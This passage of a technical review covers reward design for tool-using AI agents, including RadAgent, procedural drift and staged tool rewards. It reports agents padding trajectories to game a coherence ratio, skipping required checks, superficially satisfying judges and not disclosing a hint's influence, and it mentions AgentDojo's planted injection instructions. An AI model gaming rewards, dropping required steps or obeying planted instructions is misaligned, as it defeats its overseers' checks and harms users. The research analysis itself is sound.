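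On the CT-RATE test set, RadAgent's macro-F1 was 6.0 points higher than CT-Chat's (a 36.4% relative gain), and its micro-F1 was 5.4 points higher (19.6%). These figures imply a macro-F1 of about 22.5 for RadAgent and 16.5 for CT-Chat, and a micro-F1 of about 33 and 27.5, so the trained agent still missed or misreported many findings. Most of the improvement came from pathologies that CT-Chat often overlooks. RadAgent also scored significantly higher than CT-Chat on RadChestCT.

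Some of this gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning. Before training, the same agent with the same tools, prompt and checklist already had a higher macro-F1 than CT-Chat. Training improved the agent further, most clearly on RadChestCT, where CT-Chat had a significantly higher micro-F1 than the untrained agent but a lower one than the trained agent. This suggests that the agent learned something about using its tools that carries over to another hospital's scans.

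It is less clear what the agent learned. The disease classifier gives probabilities for 18 pathologies, apparently the same 18 that both the reward and the test use. An agent could improve its score considerably by calling the classifier on every scan and copying its positive findings into the report. That would be sensible tool use, but it would require little of the step-by-step investigation that the checklist describes. Testing the classifier alone would show how much the rest of the process adds.

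*Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) raises a related objection. A report's quality depends on both the evidence the agent gathers and the report's wording, so a reward for quality can obscure whether the agent chose its tools well. For example, an agent might ask the right question about an effusion but then describe the effusion so vaguely that the text classifier misses it. GRPO would then reinforce the question less because of the poor wording.

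That paper avoids the problem by rewarding its agent for asking about clinical information that is missing or wrong in a draft report. A separate language model makes the edits. RadAgent's shaping terms also reward tool use, but none measures whether a particular question corrected the draft.

### Resistance to misleading hints

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested how the agent responds when a user suggests a diagnosis. For each of 1,000 scans, they picked a pathology from the radiologist's report and wrote one prompt with a correct hint about it and one with a false hint. For example, if a scan showed no arterial wall calcification, the false hint would be that the user thinks there is some.

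*Robustness* is the share of originally correct predictions that stay correct after a false hint. RadAgent scored 83.7% and CT-Chat 58.9%.

The researchers attribute this to RadAgent's intermediate tool results, which can show that a hint is unsupported. Another reason may be that CT-Chat receives the hint directly when it works alone. Inside RadAgent, Qwen3-14B writes the questions for CT-Chat and can leave the hint out.

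*Faithfulness* is the share of cases in which the report, or the process that produced it, acknowledges a hint's influence, counting only cases where the hint changed the prediction to match it. RadAgent scored 37.0% and CT-Chat 0.0%. This comparison favours RadAgent because it writes out its reasoning at each step, which gives it more opportunities to mention a hint. CT-Chat writes only a report, and radiology reports do not usually discuss the user's suggestions.

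The 37.0% is also somewhat uncertain. Qwen3-235B, a language model, judged whether each trajectory acknowledged the hint. It found 61 acknowledgements, which at a rate of 37.0% implies that RadAgent followed a hint in about 165 cases. GPT-5.4 mini relabelled 161 of RadAgent's cases and agreed on 91%. If every disagreement were a false acknowledgement, faithfulness would fall to about 28%, so the researchers treat their figure as an upper bound. Even at 37%, RadAgent did not acknowledge the hint's influence in nearly two-thirds of the cases in which it followed one.

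These tests do not show that the reward made the agent more robust or more faithful. The paper compares the untrained agent with CT-Chat on accuracy only, and it does not run the hint test on the agents trained with the other two schedules. No term in the reward refers to hints. An untrained agent with the same tools and a written record might do just as well.

The faithfulness test shows only whether the agent admits that a user influenced it. To test whether a segmentation or a classifier's output influenced the report, one would have to change the tool result, as Proof-of-Use does.

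### What the trained agent does with its tools

Although the reward encouraged diversity throughout training, the agent settled on a fairly narrow routine. In the common sequences on the validation scans, it generated a draft, ran the disease classifier and then asked CT-Chat repeated questions. These sequences used three of the ten tools, giving a diversity score of 0.3. The agent made little use of the segmentation tools, slice selectors and windowing.

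This is not necessarily a failure, because the researchers see training partly as a way to discover which tools are worth using. They suggest that a hospital could turn the learned routine into a fixed workflow and switch off the other tools. But the routine also weakens the checking, because CT-Chat both writes the draft and answers most of the questions about it. If CT-Chat cannot recognise a subtle fracture, asking it again may not help.

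The process terms can reveal little about whether the agent used a result, as one published trajectory shows. CT-Chat's draft reported tiny nodules in both lungs, but the classifier then returned a negative result for lung nodules, with a probability of 0.43. The agent asked CT-Chat more questions about each part of the chest and kept the nodules in the final report. It may have had good reason to trust CT-Chat over a borderline negative, but the coherence ratio would be the same if it had ignored the classifier.

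The same report ends with "devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present". This repeats the checklist's examples almost word for word without identifying which device the patient has or where it is, though position is part of the checklist. The agent covered the item, but the sentence would not help a clinician much.

In another published trajectory, the agent handled the same item well. CT-Chat failed to answer the question about devices and asked for the scan instead. The agent extracted five slices, passed them to the slice tool and learned that the patient had central venous catheters and a surgical clip. The coherence ratio works as intended here, since it counts the extraction only because the agent then used the slices.

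The agent's habit of asking repeated questions is also consistent with an incentive in the reward. Coherence is a ratio, so an agent can raise it by adding easy calls that produce text, without removing incoherent ones. In trajectory A, nine of 12 calls are coherent. If the agent asks CT-Chat four more simple questions, 13 of 16 calls are coherent and 15 of 16 succeed. A's early reward rises from 1.467 to 1.500, the same as B's, even though A still has three incoherent calls and now has twice as many calls as B.

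There is no direct evidence that RadAgent learned to pad its trajectories in this way. A nine-item checklist takes several questions to complete, so an agent that follows it without padding will also make many text-producing calls. In the second phase, the same four questions would add only 0.015 to A's reward, while losing one mark from the judge would lower it by 0.04. The judge can therefore remove the incentive to pad, provided it classifies the extra questions as padding rather than careful checking.

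## Can a reward on the whole sequence keep an agent to a required procedure?

When RadAgent was trained without a sequence judge, it stopped following its checklist, probably because most checklist items rarely change the report. The same reasoning applies to any required step that rarely changes the answer.

### How a step disappears

Suppose the online shop requires three steps for a cancellation: confirm the customer's identity, check whether the order has shipped, and cancel it. Few orders in the training tasks have shipped, so an agent that skips the check usually gets the same result.

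Let p be the current probability that the agent makes the check. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the average update to the log-odds of making it is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (success rate with the check − success rate without it).

If the agent succeeds equally often with and without the check, the average update is zero. But if it succeeds even slightly more often without the check, training gradually removes it. Suppose the shipping lookup times out and ruins the attempt 1% of the time, while only 0.5% of the orders have shipped. Skipping the check then raises the success rate by half a percentage point. The shop might still want the check, because cancelling a shipped order could cost far more than a failed lookup, but a right-or-wrong reward counts each as one failure.

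Chance can remove a useful step as well as reinforce a useless one. It makes the check more common as often as it makes it less common, but the check is hard to recover once it becomes rare. When the agent makes the check in 10% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight attempts don't include it, so those groups provide no evidence that it is useful. If the agent stops making the check completely, the outcome reward can't reinforce it.

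*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on retail tasks modelled on τ-bench, with a reward that compared the agent's changes to the database with the correct ones. The trained model became overconfident and cancelled orders without confirming with the customer, which caused avoidable errors. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

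### What the scorer needs to know

Scoring each call separately does not penalize a skipped call. If the agent confirms the customer's identity and then cancels the order, both calls are valid and succeed, so their average score is 1, the same as for an agent that made all three required calls.

Rewards can be assigned call by call if the scorer also has access to what came before. *RLVP* (2026) describes a program that compares each action with the state just before it. The program penalises only the text of a call made before a required precondition is met, and gives credit for completing a pending requirement. In the shop example, the cancellation would get the penalty because no shipping check preceded it. The method normalises these rewards separately from the outcome reward so that the outcome reward does not outweigh them.

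So scoring individual calls can detect a skipped step if a later call depends on it. When no later call does, a score on the finished sequence is necessary. For example, the shop also requires the agent to re-read an order after changing it. If the agent cancels an order and then stops without re-reading it, no individual call breaks a rule.

According to *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a program can enforce a rule during a run only if a violation can be proved before the run ends, whatever happens next. "Check before cancelling" meets this condition because cancelling without checking proves the violation. A program can't enforce "re-read the order after cancelling" in this way, since the agent might still do it at any point until the run ends.

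### Scoring a sequence against written rules

Elkoussy and Perez write their rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. One of their examples is

G(search → F cite).

G means "at every point" and F means "now or at some later point", so whenever the agent searches, it must cite something afterwards. Three searches followed by one citation satisfy the rule, because each search has a citation after it. A further search after that citation would break the rule unless the agent cited something again.

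The compliance score is the share of the rules that the agent kept, counted by weight:

C = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules).

The rule for the full order of calls has a weight of 4. Each rule for the order of two calls or for how often the agent should call a tool has a weight of 3. Exact arguments have a weight of only 1, so that one early arithmetic error does not ruin the score.

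Leaving aside arguments, the three-step cancellation would have one rule for the full order, two for neighbouring pairs and three for the number of calls, with a total weight of 19. Skipping the shipping check breaks the full-order rule, both pair rules and one count rule. These four rules have a total weight of 13, so compliance is 6/19 ≈ 0.32.

The training reward combines compliance with two other scores:

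R = 0.5 × C + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × exp(−d),

where d is the number of edits needed to turn the agent's calls into the reference calls. A wrong argument counts as half an edit. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1 for correctness. The table applies this reward to four cancellations.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Average score per call | Compliance | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
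| All three steps, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skips the shipping check, right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Checks shipping after cancelling, right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All three steps, reports the wrong refund | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Unlike an outcome reward, this reward can give the first three attempts different scores. It also gives more for the wrong refund than for a correct cancellation without the check, which makes sense only if the procedure matters more than the answer. An agent that checks after cancelling gets a higher reward than one that never checks, although the late check can't prevent anything. A developer who considers both equally bad would need to give more weight to the order of those two calls.

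Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with this reward and GRPO, using 300 short tasks. The tools had names such as "tool_a" and performed simple arithmetic. Training raised compliance from 0.63 to 0.80 and accuracy from 7.7% to 46.2% on two kinds of procedure that were absent from the training tasks. On familiar procedures with new tool names, compliance rose from 0.65 to 0.77 and accuracy from 23.1% to 61.5%. These gains suggest that the model learned something general about following steps.

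The comparison is with the untrained model, so it does not show how much an outcome reward alone would have achieved. It might have achieved a lot, because the agent has to follow most of the steps to calculate the right answer. The answer depends less on the order of the calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no training on these tasks, answered 94% of them correctly but satisfied the rule for the full order only 15% of the time. Elkoussy and Perez think that many such violations occur because models send calls together when they should send them one after another.

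A developer can also use such rules to block calls while the agent is running. When the software blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, average compliance rose for five of seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations gave the lowest compliance for three models, probably because the agent could no longer recover. Neither method can make an agent carry out a missing last step.

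### Learning from violations

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used the decisions of a blocking program, or gate, as training data. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions, such as an order to send money to an attacker. The gate applies rules compiled from a written policy. For example, it refuses a payment if the user never named the recipient and the account has no history with them.

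Yu defines the reward as

r = success − λ × (number of violations),

but does not train on this number directly. Instead, Yu first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own successful attempts that contained no violations. A further stage used DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one attempt over another. The preferred attempts were always clean successes, while the rejected ones varied.

| Training | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
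|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on all successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean successes | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Then DPO against failures without violations | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Then DPO against any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Then DPO against attempts with violations | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The large improvement came from showing the model examples of violations. Removing violations from the successful examples made little difference, because most of those examples had none. This is encouraging for GRPO, which learns from low-scoring attempts as well as high-scoring ones, but Yu did not test the reward in that kind of training.

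Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding the guarded tools. In one training run, violations on travel tasks fell from 45.2% to zero, but task completion also fell, from 33.3% to 16.7%. The agent stopped creating calendar events even when the rules allowed them. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, after the DPO stage, the agent made no changes to the database in 60 conversations, so it broke no rule about changes. It still passed 31.7% of the time.

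Yu argues that the training data must show a guarded action in both permitted and forbidden situations. Otherwise, the agent can learn to avoid the tool rather than when to use it. The rules in AgentLTL make this less likely because they require some calls as well as forbidding others. For example, an agent that never cancelled the order would break the rule that the cancellation must occur once.

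After training, the gate still had to intervene in 8.8% of attempts, down from 39.2%, and Yu recommends keeping it as a backstop.

### Checks that need no written procedure

Writing rules for every task takes an expert's time. Some developers instead use information about the tools themselves, which is easier to collect but doesn't include a company's own requirements.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to find tools in a large library and run several at once. They first built a graph of which tools depend on which, covering 50,011 tools. Three language models voted on each relationship, and another broke ties. Before making its calls, the agent writes a plan that lists the tools, their dependencies and the order in which it will call them. The reward for this planning is

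R_phase = g × average of [L₁ × (w₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄)].

The average covers each phase of searching or calling tools. L₁ is 1 if the agent had found the tools in its plan, L₂ is 1 if the dependencies match the graph, and L₃ is 1 if the planned order respects them. L₄ is the share of scheduled calls that the agent carried out successfully. The gate g depends on the final answer, so a good plan gets no reward if the task fails.

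| Reward | Success on ToolBench | Success on API-Bank | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.7% | 24.0% | 3.76 |
| No phase reward | 44.6% | 18.0% | 3.52 |
| Phase reward without the gate | 40.6% | 20.0% | 3.43 |

Removing the phase reward lowered scores by 5.1 points on ToolBench and 6.0 on API-Bank, though the API-Bank drop is only three of 50 tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that the agent saved turns by making dependent calls before their inputs were ready. On ToolBench, using the phase reward without its gate gave worse results than using no phase reward. They explain that a plan can be consistent and still omit tools that the task needs.

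This weakness would also affect the shop's procedure. The reward compares the plan only with the part of the graph that covers the tools the agent listed. If the plan leaves out the shipping check, the two remaining steps can still match the graph, and the gate stays open because the cancellation succeeds. The ablation therefore shows that rewarding correct dependencies can help an agent complete tasks, but not that it keeps the agent from skipping steps that aren't needed for the outcome.

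Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, check the calls without using a dependency graph or a reference solution. Their reward is

R = (R_format + R_parse + R_exec + R_answer) / 10.

R_format is 1 if a program can read the calls. R_parse is up to 3 for valid tool names, parameters and data types. R_exec is 1 only if every call runs successfully, and R_answer is 5 if the answer is right. The program computes the total once for the whole sequence.

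They compared this reward with an outcome reward and with ToolRL's reference-matching reward. All three runs started from Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy on their own benchmark, DepthBench, by the number of tool calls a task requires.

| Reward | One call | Two calls | Four calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer and format | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ToolRL | 90.0% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0.0% |
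| TIER | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

TIER's advantage over the outcome reward was much smaller on BFCL, another test of tool use. TIER scored 68.9, the outcome reward 66.3 and the untrained model 64.3. ToolRL's reward scored only 37.3. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the problems with ToolRL's reward to its reference list, because the reward penalises valid solutions that differ from the list.

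Under TIER, however, an agent that skips the shipping check gets the full reward, because its two calls are valid, both succeed, and the answer is right. TIER is designed to give every valid route to the right answer the same reward. That is useful when any route will do, but a company with a required procedure does not accept every route. A reward on the whole sequence enforces a step only if it includes a test for that step.

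### Does the score need to locate the fault?

Since GRPO gives every call in a trajectory the same advantage, a low score for skipping the shipping check also makes the correct identity check less likely. This effect largely averages out if the better attempts also include the identity check. Still, a score for each turn could in principle teach the agent faster.

Tan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. It reads the whole conversation and the correct calls, then scores each turn 1, 0 or −1. At most one turn can get −1, for a serious error such as cancelling the wrong order. Completing the task adds 10 points to the reward, the turn scores can add at most 5, and a serious error subtracts 5.

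The researchers trained with GRPO and added all these scores into one number for each trajectory. The success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks rose from 51.3% with the outcome reward alone to 53.9%, which is about three more tasks out of 115. It reached 57.4% when they also trained on mathematics problems. Adding mathematics problems without the judge gave no clear improvement.

The researchers also used PPO to apply each of the judge's scores at the end of the corresponding turn. Training became unstable, and the training reward fell below that of PPO without the judge. Training was stable when they combined the scores into one number for the whole trajectory. They suspect that applying scores turn by turn makes the agent too dependent on the judge's accuracy and gives too little penalty to turns after a serious error.

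Yu found some evidence that locating the violation can help. In the DPO stage, Yu cut off each rejected attempt right after the call that the gate had denied. In a single training run, this left 9.2% of attempts with a violation, compared with 16.9% when the cut came at a random turn. On the tasks that every version completed without a technical error, the gap was 6.9 points, and its uncertainty range reached zero. Location may have been more useful here than in the work of Tan and colleagues because a fixed program identified the denied call, while they relied on a language model's judgement.

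The next table compares the information in each kind of score, using the shop's cancellation with the final re-reading included.

| What the developer scores | Skipped shipping check | Skipped final re-reading | Location of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Only if it changes the result | Only if it changes the result | None |
| Each call alone | Missed | Missed | Invalid or failed calls only |
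| Each call, given the earlier ones | Found at the cancellation | Missed, unless completing it earns a credit | The offending call |
| Each turn, judged afterwards | Found if the judge notices | Found if the judge notices | The turn, if the judge is right |
| Plan against a dependency graph | Missed if the plan omits the tool | Missed if the plan omits the tool | The phase and the failed test |
| Validity of all calls, plus the answer | Missed | Missed | The kind of error only |
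| Written rules on the finished sequence | Found | Found | The broken rule |

Written rules detect omitted steps most reliably, but only omissions that someone anticipated. A judge that reads the whole sequence can be more flexible, though an agent may learn to mislead it by performing the steps superficially.

### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Every extra reward is a proxy for what the developer wants, and a proxy can be wrong. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that many developers add such rewards to compensate for training on too few attempts. GRPO learns from a right-or-wrong reward only when a group contains both successes and failures. For a task with success rate p and a group of n attempts, the probability of this is

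1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, a group of eight attempts provides a useful signal 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. Larger groups therefore provide a signal more often on hard tasks, without a new reward.

The researchers also describe four causes of what they call policy drift. The policy can lose variety when nothing holds it close to the original model. Developers can train on attempts from an older version of the policy, or average the training loss in a way that gives long attempts too little weight. Finally, a proxy reward can lead the agent to pursue the proxy instead of the goal.

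Qwen3-14B was trained on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday applications. The reward was 1 only if the final state passed every test. Average success rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on the ordinary test set and from 19.7% to 66.1% on the harder one. The leaderboard entry scored 86.9% and 67.6% on these sets and ranked first when it was submitted in February 2026. This shows that a fairly small open model can learn long tasks from outcomes alone.

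Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, make a similar case for customer-service agents. They argue that complex rewards can discourage an agent from trial and error, whereas a single reward for completing the task lets it find its own way of handling a conversation. The agent gets no reward for correct formatting or successful calls that don't solve the problem. Fine-tuning on examples raised their 32-billion-parameter model's score on τ-bench's retail tasks from 47.6% to 58.9%, and training with GRPO and simulated customers then raised it to 72.6%.

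The training tasks also came from τ-bench's retail and airline sets, so the telecom tasks in τ²-bench are a better test of generalisation. On those tasks, the initial fine-tuning on examples lowered the model's score from 24.8% to 19.3%, and training with the outcome reward then raised it to 28.3%.

If a task's outcome already includes everything the developer cares about, extra rewards may not be worth the risk of error they add. But Pu and colleagues' experiments provide only weak evidence that proxy rewards are harmful. Using smaller groups lowered success by 16.4 points and reusing attempts lowered it by 17.4, while replacing their reward with a more detailed one lowered it by 1.8. They ran each version once, so the 1.8-point drop could be chance. The more detailed reward was the share of final tests the agent passed, so it gave partial credit for the outcome and didn't measure whether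 the agent followed a procedure.

### Two kinds of drift

Pu and colleagues use "policy drift" to mean that the policy's distribution of attempts moves away from the one the training update assumes. The main symptom is falling entropy, which means the agent's choices become less varied. When they removed the penalty that kept the policy close to the original model, entropy collapsed after about 70 steps and progress stalled.

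Procedural drift, the loss of required steps, can happen without any such collapse. An agent could vary its wording, solve tasks in many ways and keep improving, yet never check whether an order has shipped. It could also lose nearly all its variety and still follow a checklist perfectly. Pu and colleagues' results show how to prevent the collapse, but success rates and entropy contain little information about procedural drift.

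Their penalty for moving away from the original model might still help with both. If the original model usually checks shipping when instructed, training with the penalty should be less likely to remove that behavior. But the penalty can't teach a step the original model often skips, and one strong enough to protect every existing behavior could also slow useful learning.

The two sides also define success differently. Zhao and colleagues' reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task, although they describe it as 1 only when the agent does so "in accordance with the system prompt", which contains the company's rules. They simplified τ-bench's scoring by removing the requirement to give the customer certain information. They found that this requirement made it harder for the agent to learn correct tool calls.

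During training, the agent made fewer calls to a calculator, a tool for writing down its thoughts and a tool for transferring the customer to a human. The researchers interpret this as greater efficiency. The drop could also be procedural drift if the company's rules required some of those calls. Fewer transfers might also mean that the agent solved more problems itself. Deciding between these explanations would require counting the calls separately for cases where the rules required them.

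### When the outcome already covers the procedure

In some tasks, breaking a rule usually makes the outcome wrong. τ²-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change often fails the task. Among successful attempts at its airline tasks, Yu found a violation in only one of 152 with the gate active and 10 of 189 without it. Violations were more common with another model, which broke a rule in 17 of 98 successful runs. On AgentDojo, 71 of 570 successes contained a violation, though in 26 of those 71 the gate had wrongly refused something the user requested.

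These rates are much lower than the 27–78% that Cao and colleagues found on τ-bench, but the two studies used different models and different rules. Yu's airline figures concern changes to the database, while Cao and colleagues also counted false statements to customers and other faults that leave the database unchanged. So whether an outcome reward covers the procedure depends on which parts of the procedure the developer includes.

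The strong results from outcome rewards are compatible with the argument for sequence-level rewards. An AppWorld agent has to find the right information and change the right records to pass the final tests, so an outcome reward teaches it those steps. But the result is the same whether or not an agent verifies an honest customer's identity or checks the shipping status of an order that has not shipped, so skipping these checks does not lower an outcome reward.

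One solution is to change the tasks instead of the reward. If 10% of the orders in training had shipped, and cancelling a shipped order counted as a failure, the shipping check would prevent failures in 10% of tasks. This would outweigh a lookup that fails 1% of the time, so an outcome reward would favour the check. Adding impostors would do the same for the identity check. This works only if the agent cannot recognise these cases without checking. It also does not help with required steps that never affect the outcome, such as recording the reason for a cancellation in a log that no test examines.

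For such steps, a developer could keep a right-or-wrong reward but give it only to attempts that succeed and break no rules. Yu's filter uses this standard for successful attempts. The agent can still take any permitted route, and an attempt that follows the rules but gets the wrong answer earns nothing. But few early attempts may qualify. If an agent completes 60% of tasks but follows all the rules in only 5% of those, its success rate under the stricter standard is 3%. By Pu and colleagues' formula, a group of eight attempts would then provide a signal 22% of the time, and a group of 32 would do so 62% of the time. In groups without a signal, a graded score such as Elkoussy and Perez's could still give more reward to attempts that broke fewer rules.

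## Should the agent explore tools first and be constrained later?

RadAgent's developers waited until step 90 to add their sequence judge, and a run with the judge from the start produced worse reports. The general argument for waiting is that training can reinforce only the tool calls an agent tries, so an early penalty can make the agent drop a tool before it has learned to use it well.

### Why the order could matter

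Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions about images correctly without tools. At first it crops the wrong places, so cropping lowers its accuracy to 50%, but with practice cropping would raise it to 90%. An outcome reward discourages cropping from the start, and a penalty per call speeds up the decline, until the agent crops too rarely to get better at it. A temporary reward for good crops could keep the tool in use until it starts to raise accuracy.

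Constraints can also come too late. Once nearly every attempt includes a crop, a fixed penalty for using the tool has almost no effect under GRPO. A penalty per call could still reduce the number of crops, but only if some attempts make fewer than others.

### Tool skills first, accuracy second

ToolsRL, the method in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, separates learning to use tools from learning to answer. It trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom, rotate and flip images and to draw lines or points on them. The reward depends on tool skill and format for 200 steps, then on accuracy and format for another 200.

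In the tool stage, the agent might have to zoom in on an object and report which crop shows it. A program compares its calls with a known answer, such as a box around the object. The reward is

R = ½(R_global + R_answer) + R_format,

where R_global is the score of the best tool result anywhere in the trajectory and R_answer is the score of the result that the agent names in its answer. An agent that finds the object in its third crop but names the fourth, which misses it, gets 1 for R_global and 0 for R_answer.

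The scoring tolerates imprecise crops:

crop score = 2TP / (2TP + 0.1 × FP + FN),

where TP is the area of the object inside the crop, FP is the extra area around it and FN is the area of the object that the crop misses. A crop that contains the whole object plus four times as much background scores 2/2.4 ≈ 0.83. If extra area counted as heavily as missed area, the same crop would score 0.33 and fall below the cut-off of 0.5 for earning a reward. Counting them equally reduced the agent's zooming from 3.2 calls per question to 2.1 on VisualProbe, a visual search benchmark, and its accuracy from 46.3% to 42.9%. This supports the argument against strict early penalties.

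A similar problem arose with drawing. When the agent earned credit only for marks within 10 pixels of the right place, it almost never discovered how to draw usefully and marked points 0.23 times per sample. Partial credit for near misses raised that rate to 0.64.

The next table compares ToolsRL with other ways of training the same model. The document scores come from a test in which many pages are rotated or flipped.

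| Training | Tool calls per sample | Document score | VisualProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward alone | About 1 | 62.6 | 41.9% |
| Accuracy reward plus a bonus for right answers that used a tool | Slightly more | 71.1 | 44.1% |
| Tool and accuracy rewards together | Often none | 58.1 | 41.4% |
| Full ToolsRL | About 3–5 in the accuracy stage | 77.3 | 46.5% |
| ToolsRL with R_answer only | Relatively low in the tool stage | 65.4 | 39.7% |
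| ToolsRL with R_global only | Very high in the tool stage | 60.3 | 43.4% |

The tool reward has two parts, R_answer and R_global. With R_answer alone, the agent calls tools cautiously and explores less. With R_global alone, it makes many redundant calls, because one good result earns full credit no matter how many others are bad.

The run with both rewards together is the most useful comparison because it had the same reward terms without the schedule. It did worse on documents than the accuracy reward alone, while the staged version did much better. Part of the 19-point gap may come from longer training, if the single-stage run lasted 200 steps and the staged one 400. Staging made little difference on TableVQA, a test of questions about tables, where the staged and joint versions scored 70.2% and 70.5%. It seems to help most where the agent needs the tool, such as when a page is upside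 down.

The agent kept using tools throughout the accuracy stage, although tool use was no longer directly rewarded. The paper presents this as evidence of a lasting strategy rather than a temporary response to the bonus. That fits the cropping example, in which a tool becomes worth using after practice. But an accuracy reward doesn't discourage needless calls, so some of them may be habit. On ChartQA-Pro, a set of questions about charts, the agent made about 2.7 calls per question and scored only one or two points higher than the agent trained for accuracy alone.

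### From detailed to sparse rewards

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of schedule. Their agents plan trips in TravelPlanner, a benchmark with six tools for finding things such as flights, restaurants and accommodation. An itinerary must satisfy commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and the user's constraints, such as a budget.

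They compared four rewards. The *sparse* reward gives credit only when the itinerary passes every check. The *semi-sparse* reward also gives credit for passing all the commonsense checks or all the user's constraints, and the *dense* reward adds credit for the share of checks passed. The *dense-to-sparse* reward uses the dense version for two epochs (passes through the training data), the semi-sparse version for the next two and the sparse version for the last.

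All the agents first learned from about 1,200 successful examples. Wu and colleagues then trained them with GRPO on 1,000 other queries. The table shows success on TravelPlanner and average accuracy on seven unfamiliar sets of factual questions, for which the agents had only a Wikipedia search tool.

| Reward | Trips, 1.5B | Trips, 3B | Trips, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
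|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Dense to sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need staged rewards, while the 7-billion-parameter model can learn directly from the dense reward. A plausible reason is that a sparse reward provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails. If every query were equally hard, then at the initial success rates about 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success for the smallest model, compared with 83% for the largest. Partial credit early in training should therefore help the smallest model most.

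But the evidence for the smaller models is weak. The schedule beat the best unchanging reward by 1.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.7 points at 3 billion, and with only 1,000 test queries these differences could easily be chance. At the smallest size, the next-best reward was the sparse one, which should have been hurt most by a lack of early guidance. The result is clearer for the largest model, where the schedule scored below all three unchanging rewards and 5.8 points behind the dense one.

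On unfamiliar questions, the schedule gave the worst result of any reward at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 3 billion. At 7 billion it came second, slightly below the model trained only on examples. The dense reward lowered that model's accuracy by 5.2 points, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to travel planning. There is no consistent evidence that a schedule prevents this drop.

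These rewards also score the itinerary, not the tool calls. The experiment therefore tests how detailed the feedback should be at each point in training, but provides little evidence about when to start penalising calls or enforcing a procedure.

### Paying once for each tool

A more direct way to ensure exploration is to reward it. *AgentGL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. The agent can make up to four searches with four tools. Two tools look at an item's neighbours, one finds items central to the network, and one finds items with similar text.

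In the exploration stage, the agent receives a *coverage reward* of 0.5 for each different tool it tries, with nothing more for repeating a tool. Entropy regularisation, which some visual agents use, encourages varied output in general, whereas this reward specifically encourages the use of different tools. Trying all four tools adds 2.0, compared with 1.5 for a right answer, so the agent can receive more reward for a wrong answer after using all four tools than for a right answer without using any.

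The efficiency stage removes the coverage reward. After each search, the software inserts a sentence prompting the agent to review the results and decide whether it needs another search. A new reward adds 0.5 if each piece of reasoning after a search is at least 100 tokens long, and otherwise subtracts 0.2. The table shows the average results for a 7-billion-parameter model over seven datasets.

| Training | Searches per question | Accuracy |
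|---|---|---|
| Exploration stage only | 3.99 | 65.9% |
| Efficiency stage only | 0.02 | 62.7% |
| Both stages | 3.29 | 68.4% |

Without the exploration stage, the agent almost completely stopped searching. The reasoning reward may have contributed, because under the published formula an agent that never searches has no short reasoning to penalise and so gets the bonus automatically. But searching also died out in the exploration stage when the researchers removed the coverage reward. That stage has no reasoning reward, so the lack of an incentive to explore was apparently enough to stop the agent searching.

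Early habits can persist even under the full method, which reduced searches by only 17.5%. Removing the inserted sentence eliminated that reduction. The habits probably persist because GRPO calculates advantages by comparing attempts. Once every attempt uses all four tools, they all earn the same coverage reward, so withdrawing it doesn't change their advantages. The inserted sentence probably helped by producing some attempts with fewer searches, which training could then compare with the others. With the sentence but without the reasoning reward, searches fell at first and later returned to about their earlier level.

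ToolsRL was designed so that early tool use would persist. That persistence became an obstacle in AgentGL, where the agent was meant to explore first and then search less.

### Substituting a better tool

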